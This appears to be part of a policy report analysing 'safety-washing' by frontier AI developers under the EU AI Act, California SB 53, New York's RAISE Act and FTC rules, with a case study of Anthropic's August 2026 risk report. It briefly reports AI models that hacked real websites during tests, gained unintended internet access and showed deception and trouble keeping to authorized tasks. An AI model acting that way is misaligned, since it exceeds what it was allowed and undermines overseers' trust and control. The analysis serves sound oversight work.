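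The EU AI Office has started gently. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls private "technical compliance dialogues" with companies its "first tool of choice". Most of the relevant companies have signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show they follow the rules. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office's choices in its first months will decide whether companies take the code seriously.

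The hacks may lead to the Commission's first formal cases. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

It is doubtful whether the Act covers either incident, because it exempts research activities and both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the hacks could still count as a failure to assess risk, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach. A company with a turnover of €20 billion still can't safely ignore the question, because even a 5% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of €30 million, which would pay for a lot of work on containing its models.

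### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

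SB 53 also comes close to a legal ban on safety-washing. It prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework.

The ban is narrow. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so a false claim that a chatbot is safe for children falls outside the ban. The ban also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect a marketing team that relied on a careful but mistaken report from its testers, even though its claim would count as safety-washing under a definition that doesn't require intent. It wouldn't protect an executive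 who sincerely but unreasonably believed a false claim.

Only California's Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators cut the cap from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption, and made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential.

Suppose a false claim would bring a developer $5 million, and exposure would cost it $50 million in reputational damage. Without a fine, the claim is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 10%. A $1 million fine lowers that threshold to 9.8%. The original $10 million fine would have lowered it to 8.3%, still a small reduction.

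New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies most of SB 53, including the ban on false statements. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an office, funded by developers, to run the scheme. The maximum penalties fell here too, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

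| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Fine for misleading the regulator | Yes | Yes, about catastrophic risk | Yes, about catastrophic risk |
| Fine for misleading the public | Not listed | Yes, about catastrophic risk | Yes, about catastrophic risk |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

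### Promises that companies write for themselves

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack, as Pho (2026) explains in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law mainly requires developers to report incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm. They must also report models that deceive them, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and there is a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, now thinks it was a mistake to make it so narrow.

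SB 53 mainly requires companies to keep promises they choose themselves. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking such a promise, first in February 2026 over the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law required so little.

The accusation in September was more specific. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It assessed both under its older Preparedness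 Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not assess loss of control.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That would be a smaller failure, but it would still leave its compliance in question, because SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks.

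A company that had promised only to "consider relevant risks" could not have broken its promise in this way. The law punishes broken promises but gives companies little reason to make precise ones. New York's legislators may have seen this problem, because their law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's omits those words. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, treats how much detail frameworks should include as one of the main choices California still has to make.

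### Federal cases about AI washing

The FTC has been much more active on AI claims than on green ones. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) reports that the agency had filed thirteen AI-washing cases since 2024, and that seven of the last eight involved marketing to other businesses. Holland & Knight (2026) counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the two law firms presumably define the practice differently.

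Holland & Knight describe the targets as companies that allegedly exaggerated or invented what their AI could do. The thirteenth case, for example, was against three marketing companies over an "Active Listening" tool. The closest precedent for a case about safety is probably the FTC's December 2024 action against IntelliVision, which had claimed without good evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision's claim was about harm, but the company doesn't build frontier models, and the claim was far easier to test than one about catastrophic risk.

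In September 2025 the FTC also demanded information from seven companies about how they protect children and teenagers who use their chatbots, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). This was an inquiry, not a charge of deception.

In other areas, the federal government has been easing its oversight of AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review any investigation or order that might "unduly burden AI innovation", according to an article on Mondaq. The FTC later set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

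In a proposed policy statement, the FTC suggests that companies may deceive consumers if they secretly distort their models' answers for ideological reasons. As evidence that AI companies promise accuracy, the statement quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", according to PPC Land. The FTC has examined this safety slogan only for what it implies about objectivity. If the agency applied its argument in the oil companies' case to AI, it would probably treat "safe" as puffery.

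### Lax in America, uncertain in Europe

Delmas and Burbano group lax regulation with uncertain regulation, but frontier AI developers mostly face the first in America and the second in Europe. American law is lax about safety claims because the penalties are tiny beside a large developer's revenue and nobody routinely checks whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to detect violations. European law provides for serious fines, but it is not yet clear whether they apply to accidents in a laboratory.

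There is some regulatory uncertainty in America too. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. But this uncertainty can't matter much to a company with billions in revenue, because the maximum penalty is $1 million.

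State attorneys general might change that by using other laws. California's, Rob Bonta, is building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), and has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states has demanded an explanation from the company. These actions are mostly responses to harm, however, so a developer that exaggerates its safety but has no accident has much less to fear from them.

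### What outside evaluators can check

In the 2011 framework, campaigners and the media deter false claims by raising the chance of exposure. AI has more technical watchdogs than green advertising does. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks and whether they could be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests to break models' safeguards. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks experts to grade developers from published documents and companies' survey answers.

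How much they can check depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | What a checker needs | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model refuses to help with weapons" | The released model | Almost any competent tester |
| "We follow our safety framework" | A specific framework and published results | Readers of documents, such as the Midas Project |
| "We contain the models we use internally" | Unreleased models and company records | Testers whom the company invites, or a regulator with legal powers |

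To check the last kind of claim, METR and the UK institute rely on the developer's cooperation. The developer can limit their time, withhold records or invite somebody else next time. An evaluator can still publish a harsh report, but it has a reason to be diplomatic if it wants access to the next model. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can fine a company that refuses access. SB 53 requires developers to report how far outsiders took part in their risk assessments but sets no minimum, so a developer that involved no outsiders can comply by saying so.

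Even honest evaluators can help a company mislead people. Suppose a model has a serious fault that each outside test has a 30% chance of missing. If the developer commissions four independent tests, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 76%. The developer can then publish only the clean result, and nobody has written anything false. This is harder if the developer named its tests in its framework beforehand, because SB 53 then requires it to publish the results.

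Accidents also expose developers, but unevenly, because a model that hacks another company leaves a victim who can complain, while one that misbehaves inside the laboratory may leave only an internal record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have publicized further incidents since the summer, according to Mission Local, while members of Congress have had little success obtaining OpenAI's records. The public still gets most of its information about models inside these companies from the companies themselves.

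This weakens Delmas and Burbano's prediction for AI developers, because the prediction depends on monitors being independent of the firms they watch. A company can expect close checks on claims about its released products and loose checks on claims about its own conduct. If scrutiny deters safety-washing, it should mainly deter exaggeration about products, and companies should shift towards exaggerating about their conduct.

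### What customers and investors reward

Customers want some kinds of safety. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files cares whether the agent will delete or leak them, and will notice if it does. Developers therefore have a reason both to advertise this kind of safety and to deliver it.

Catastrophic risk is different because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A customer gains nothing personally by choosing the developer least likely to help a stranger build a biological weapon. Customers may still like to hear that a company takes such risks seriously, much as shoppers like a green label, but they have no way to tell afterwards whether the company did.

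Investors can also have a financial reason to prefer publicity to better safeguards. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage, and safeguards costing $300 million would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would benefit from the safeguards. But shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is only $100 million. A purely financial investor would rather not buy the safeguards, and might see a $1 million campaign to reassure customers and regulators as a better investment.

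The example assumes that investors care only about money and that a smaller accident couldn't ruin the company first. Product safety and catastrophic safety may also overlap, since the same weak containment can harm both customers and strangers. Still, the example shows how investors can want a reputation for safety more than safety itself, as with green claims.

The law protects investors from false statements better than it protects the public. Under US securities law, people who buy newly issued shares can sue, without waiting for an attorney general, if the company's registration statement contains a materially false statement or omits something important. SB 53 allows no such suits over false safety statements, and it excludes lost share value from the damage that makes a risk catastrophic. A developer that sells shares to the public therefore has good reason to describe its dangers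 more frankly to investors than in its advertising. Comparing the two descriptions would be a simple test for safety-washing. A longer list of dangers in the investor documents wouldn't be enough evidence, because lawyers also add every conceivable risk to them as a precaution. Stronger evidence would be specific facts that a company had disclosed to investors and contradicted elsewhere.

### Rivals and the calls for a slowdown

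Competition is probably the strongest external pressure on AI developers, and it affects what they do as well as what they claim. Suppose two developers could each spend three more months testing a model. The table gives invented profits for one of them.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | $1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Releases now | $1.4 billion | $0.7 billion |

Each developer earns more by releasing early, whether or not its rival waits. Both therefore release early and earn $0.7 billion each, when each could have earned $1 billion if both had waited. A penalty for early release would have to exceed $400 million to make waiting the better choice in both cases. California's $1 million penalty would not change the decision, even if the developer had promised in its framework to wait.

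Some frameworks allow for competitive pressure. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any such change. By disclosing this condition, OpenAI avoided making a promise that it might not keep. But it could also weaken its safeguards and still comply with its framework, so SB 53's duty to follow the framework would offer little protection when competition is fiercest. A developer that advertises such a safeguard without mentioning the condition gives people a better impression than the facts support.

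The same incentives can explain why company heads ask for rules that they won't adopt alone. On 14 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for federal regulation and for government help in coordinating an international treaty with China to slow AI development. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for a slowdown. In the table, a developer can consistently release now and ask for a rule that makes both developers wait, because it would earn more if both waited.

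Critics often describe such appeals as "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A slowdown would suit the leading companies if it froze the ranking while they were ahead, and costly safety rules can be harder on a start-up than on a large company. A common reply is that the rules can exempt small companies, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely do with their revenue threshold. Such exemptions address the concern about start-ups, but not the concern about a frozen ranking, which would depend on how a treaty treated companies close behind the leaders.

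Companies might also support a weak law to prevent a stronger one. Anthropic backed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI opposed it. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request could be an attempt to repair OpenAI's image, but asking for a specific, tougher law is better evidence of sincerity than a general call for a treaty that may never happen, because legislators can pass the law the company asked for.

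A company's call for a slowdown is misleading if the company implies that it is already holding back when it isn't, or if it lobbies privately against the rules it requests in public. The call isn't safety-washing merely because it serves the company's interests.

Delmas and Burbano also point out that companies copy their competitors' claims. In AI, this imitation is partly a legal requirement. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice, and the law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". This should spread good practices faster, but it gives a company little reason to admit that the consensus is inadequate.

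### Whether stricter law could silence developers

Competition and weak American law apply to frontier AI developers with few changes from the 2011 framework. Customer and investor demand applies mainly to product safety, where buyers can notice a failure, and its effect on claims about catastrophic risk is harder to predict. Monitoring applies least well, because the evaluators with the most access to a company often need its permission.

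Stricter laws against misleading claims may discourage companies from speaking. After Canada tightened its law on green claims, many companies deleted the ones they had made. A ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could likewise make AI executives and researchers say less about it. SB 53 seems too mild to have that effect on a large company, because it lacks Canada's heavy fines and reversed burden of proof, and it protects reasonable mistakes.

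Lyon and Maxwell's model suggests that higher penalties for greenwashing are most likely to silence companies that don't know their own records well, because investors forgive silence from such companies. A better-informed company might respond by disclosing everything. Tests of AI models are often unreliable, so many developers may not know how safe their models are. If so, better testing would do more for openness than a bigger fine.

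California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish certain documents, so they can't stay completely silent. They can still respond in less obvious ways, by dropping extra results they used to publish voluntarily, redacting more to protect trade secrets or security, or making their promises vaguer. The law requires companies to describe and justify their redactions, so those will at least be visible.

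Companies seem most likely to respond by making vaguer promises. When a large developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Researchers could count the promises in each version that an outsider could catch a company breaking, such as a commitment to assign a risk tier before release. If the count falls after accusations like the Midas Project's, the law is leading companies to promise less. The law is working as California intended if companies keep the specific promises and start publishing the missing assessments.

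## Incentives, culture and judgement inside frontier AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI face the same laws and compete for the same customers, so outside pressure alone can't explain why one would exaggerate its safety more than the other. Outsiders learn about incentives, culture and judgement inside these companies mainly from people who resign, the companies' own reports, and METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks in 2026.

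### What staff equity rewards

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning in an X post that AI could end humanity. The post drew more than 115 million views. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Equity is a much less targeted incentive than a quota for green publicity, because it rewards anything that raises the company's value, including a fast release or a good reputation for safety. An employee with $4 million of shares who finds a worrying test result would lose $200,000 if publishing it cut the company's value by 5%.

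Equity can also discourage an employee from hiding an unfavourable result. If she holds $4 million in shares, and hiding the result carries a 20% chance of a later scandal that would cut the company's value by 30%, silence costs her $240,000 on average. She does better by publishing if that would cost her less. A public share offering weakens this incentive, because once she is free to trade she can sell before anyone exposes the problem.

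Coxon's lost equity is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. It also shows that money doesn't keep everyone from leaving. Nobody outside the company can tell how many colleagues shared his view and stayed until their shares vested.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

According to Anthropic's filing for a public share offering on 26 October 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. This is meant to give control of the board to people who don't profit from a higher valuation. However, the seven co-founders' holding company owns a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

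The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces but doesn't remove their personal gain from exaggeration. A founder with $5 billion of shares would still keep $1 billion. Founders may also care how much money their chosen causes receive.

Research on ordinary companies only partly supports Anthropic's Trust. Keresztúri and colleagues found less greenwashing where boards had more independent members, which favours this arrangement. But Su and Sauerwald found that outside directors restrained overconfident chief executives better when the directors knew the subject and owned shares. Share ownership seems less useful for catastrophic risks, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

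The Trust also has to use its powers. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the Trust could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models but did not. This mattered less because Anthropic gave METR access to a private version of the report. But Anthropic can withdraw that kind of access more easily than it can refuse a request from the Trust, which elects most of its board.

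### Resignations and ethical climate

PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of prioritizing the race to beat each other. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

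Anthropic had issued no corporate response to Coxon when TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* appeared, but two senior employees publicly confirmed some of what he said. Fortune (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (making AI systems act as people intend). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

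Coxon's charge suggests an egoistic climate, but it mainly concerns how quickly the companies build AI. It would be directly relevant to safety-washing if staff also felt they had to keep bad results out of public statements. Robinson's criticism is more relevant because he was responsible for the reports, but a "broken" culture could mean careless testing, bad management or pressure to soften them.

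Fortune counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023. But departures are also a poor way to compare companies, because one whose staff are free to complain may produce more public criticism than one where people keep quiet. Hubinger contradicted any reassuring account of Anthropic while still working there. That is hard to reconcile with the obedient culture that Blome and colleagues linked to greenwashing, or with the Volkswagen supervisor who told engineers not to get caught.

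A benevolent climate could also lead to exaggeration at an AI developer. The August report contains a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating at the frontier. An employee who believes the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders might think an embarrassing disclosure would harm everyone, and might soften it without thinking about her shares.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. Researchers could measure safety culture more directly with an anonymous survey at several developers, asking staff what they would expect to happen to a colleague who insisted on publishing an unflattering result, and whether they had seen it happen.

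### Promises and safeguards that fell short

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team researching how to align superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20%.

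Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. The company said it was integrating the work into its other research. Only its records of computing time could show whether that work continued on the promised scale.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because a fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 a few years later, the pledge would cover 20 units, or 2% of the later total. OpenAI could have kept its word while many readers believed that a fifth of all its computing power was going to safety.

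Competition for scarce chips and hyperbolic discounting are better explanations here than inertia. A product team needs the chips this week, while the benefit of research on superintelligence is years away. Inertia would make a willing company deliver late, but OpenAI closed the team within a year.

Poor internal communication is a more plausible explanation for a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. The company uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in the August report.

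If the staff who publicized the safeguards didn't know how contractors used the models, they gave a false impression without lying. Alternatively, the safety team may have known and decided that contractors posed little risk. That decision might have been defensible, but the public would still have believed that the filters covered more than they did. Internal messages from before April 2026 could show which happened.

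In another case, communication between departments would not have helped because nobody knew about the problem. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's model had unintended internet access 141,006 times during a test and hacked real websites in three incidents. Staff discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted them to review old tests. Delmas and Burbano advise passing information from technical staff to publicists, but this works only if the technical staff have checked for problems.

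### When OpenAI held a model back

OpenAI has also acted against its short-term commercial interest. On 7 August 2026 it said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, beyond the company's "critical" threshold (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). On 18 August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily, which also reported that a release had been delayed for a safety review.

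In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deception and more trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A firm that cared only about looking safe would have little reason to give up a release, so these decisions are evidence that at least some of OpenAI's safety checks affect what it releases. But OpenAI made all these decisions after the Hugging Face hack in July, when it could expect officials to watch it closely and another accident would have harmed it more than usual.

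Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may also have made business sense, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The pause on 7 August is better evidence of concern for outsiders, because many customers would pay for a model that is good at hacking, and the victims of its misuse would mostly be strangers.

If the Midas Project's complaint about the missing risk tiers is right, OpenAI's record from the same months is uneven. A developer can have strict release tests and still be careless about its published commitments, which is another reason to assess each claim separately.

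### Confidence about progress and confidence about safety

In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, 91% of the AI company staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

Expecting fast progress is different from being optimistic about safety. Many people at these companies think that faster progress makes AI more dangerous, and Hubinger's estimate is pessimistic. If staff overestimate how quickly AI will improve, they may overestimate the danger too.

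They could still be too optimistic about their own company, as the new entrepreneurs were about their own businesses. An engineer might fear AI in general but trust the safeguards she helped to build. Researchers could ask staff at two developers to estimate the chance of a serious accident at each company within a year. If Anthropic's staff said 5% for Anthropic and 15% for OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff said the reverse, at least one group would be too optimistic about its own employer relative to the other company.

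Corrections to past judgements are also evidence. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against people's intentions, as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" and, according to Mowshowitz, applied the higher rating to February as well. METR (2026) reviewed a different part of the February report, on AI-automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards.

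One correction towards greater danger is weak evidence of bias, since Anthropic had learned from security incidents in the meantime. A long series of corrections in the same direction would be much stronger evidence. Unbiased forecasters should be too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic, unless they face a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet.

Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A commenter in a LessWrong thread started by wunan doubted earlier self-reports from Anthropic, citing a METR trial in which experienced programmers using early-2025 tools believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but that doesn't necessarily make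 programmers better at judging their own speed.

### Thresholds written in advance

A developer can promise safeguards today and put off implementing them until its models become more dangerous. Hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate rewards too much weight, makes even sincere promises of this kind easy to break. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly addresses this by tying safeguards to thresholds the company defines in advance.

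For AI research, the threshold is reached when automation by AI doubles the pace of progress, compared with the pace before AI sped it up. Anthropic regards this as an early warning. By the time its models reach the threshold, the company plans to have carried out ambitious projects to protect them from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to look for problems in the logs. Its internal testers should by then be better at breaking its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes.

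A threshold of this kind works like a signed contract that holds a manager prone to hyperbolic discounting to next year's work. But Anthropic can rewrite its policy on its own, unlike a party to a contract. TNW reports that Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in the policy in February 2026, and the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) list updated thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

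Mowshowitz finds the new wording on AI research acceptable, though harder to follow. He is more worried about the new wording on biological weapons, because it covers only whether AI could replace scarce human experts. He expects developers to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act cautiously if a model is plainly dangerous but stays below the threshold, so he doesn't think the companies' rules are just for show.

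A company may change its policy because of new evidence or because its managers are impatient. Changes based on evidence would be expected to tighten rules in some cases and loosen them in others, at no particular time. Managers who discount hyperbolically would mostly loosen rules shortly before they have to make the sacrifice those rules require. Competition could produce the same timing, because a rival's release also gives the company more to lose from a promised delay.

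A waiting period would help in either case. If a company could loosen a threshold only for models that it starts training at least six months later, it could still correct a bad rule, but managers couldn't change the rule to let through a model they were impatient to release.

### Judging one release at a time

In the August report, Anthropic assesses the risks from misalignment in its existing models, including an unreleased one called Model 2, and considers how these models could affect later ones. Mowshowitz also wants forecasts of the risks from future models. Assessing only existing models makes the work easier to check, but it resembles the cosmetics company's decision to approve a campaign without considering the bottles it would have to change.

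Small risks add up over many releases. If each release carries an independent 0.5% chance of a catastrophe, the company can reasonably call each one low-risk, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten releases is 4.9%. A release may also bring in money and data that make the next model more capable, and assessing each release separately misses this effect.

Anthropic estimates both the total risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning the risk they add given that other developers' models are available. Even accurate estimates of marginal risk can lead to a bad collective result. If five developers each sell a model that could help a criminal equally well, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the criminal would use one of the other four. The danger would remain unless all five withdrew their models.

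Focusing on marginal risk needn't involve any bias, since a company that can't influence its rivals has good reason to ask what its own decision would change. It becomes misleading when the company reports marginal risk in a way that makes readers think the total risk is small. Anthropic reduces this problem by reporting both.

### Anthropic's August risk report

All three levels of the 2011 framework could also apply to a claim in the August report. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold that would have required the promised safeguards.

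METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of METR's findings, describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

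METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was therefore not clearly false, but it could leave readers more confident than Anthropic was that its models remained below the threshold.

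| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | End of the period that the risk report covers |
| 12 August | METR's access to internal data begins |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the risk report |
| 26 October | Anthropic files for a public share offering |
| 5 November | METR publishes its findings |
| 10 November | Anthropic says in an amended filing that it has met the threshold |

In the amended filing, Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models, so it did not concede that the August wording was wrong.

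At the external level, the coming share offering could have given Anthropic a reason to play down the speed-up, because crossing a danger threshold might have brought costly safeguards and more attention from regulators just before the sale. But investors also like rapid progress, so the offering gave the company a reason to exaggerate the speed-up. The offering would explain playing it down only if Anthropic thought that a crossed threshold would worry investors more than faster research would please them, and if the people who settled the wording knew a sale was planned.

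Rivalry is another external explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Concern about rivals may justify withholding training data and methods, but it is hard to see how a rival could use the admission that the acceleration factor might exceed 2.

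The authors wrote down the uncertainty, so poor communication at the organizational level can't mean that nobody in the company knew about it. The caveat could have disappeared in editing, for example if an editor told to remove sensitive figures cut the whole passage that contained them without noticing how this changed the conclusion. Time could also have mattered, because the report described the situation on 15 July and staff kept adopting better models.

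The natural explanation at the individual level is optimism, since managers who hoped to be below the threshold may have given too much weight to reasons for lowering the estimate. But people without Anthropic's incentives also underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. The general enthusiasm of Anthropic's staff would also have raised the estimate rather than lowered it.

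The measurements also left room for honest disagreement. By October, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. If only AI's share counts towards the threshold of 2, a simple calculation gives a factor of 1.8 (1 + 0.8 × 1), which falls short. But Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

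Optimism and uncertainty can explain why Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, but not why the public version was more definite than the private one, since the authors had already recorded their doubts. That difference must have come from whoever edited the report or decided what to publish.

Some evidence counts against deliberate concealment. METR gave Anthropic the right to redact non-public information, and Anthropic still let METR publish the contrast between the two versions. The company also warned earlier in 2026 that AI was speeding up its own development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. A company trying to hide the speed-up would be unlikely to do either. Still, Anthropic may have been willing to admit acceleration in general but reluctant to admit crossing a line that required it to act.

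| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the threshold before a share sale | Messages linking the wording to investors or to the cost of the safeguards |
| Protecting secrets from rivals | A record of which secret the missing caveat would have revealed |
| Poor communication | Authors who were surprised by the published wording |
| Optimism | Earlier internal forecasts that were usually too reassuring |

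The edit history of the August report would be the most useful document, because it would show who removed or reworded the caveat and what reason they gave. Other edits would also help. Suppose an outside reviewer found ten differences in tone between the private and public versions, and the public version was more reassuring in nine. If the edits had nothing to do with the company's image and were equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of at least nine being more reassuring would be about 1%. The reviewer would still need to ask the editors why they made the changes, since a habit of cutting doubts to make documents read more smoothly could produce the same pattern.
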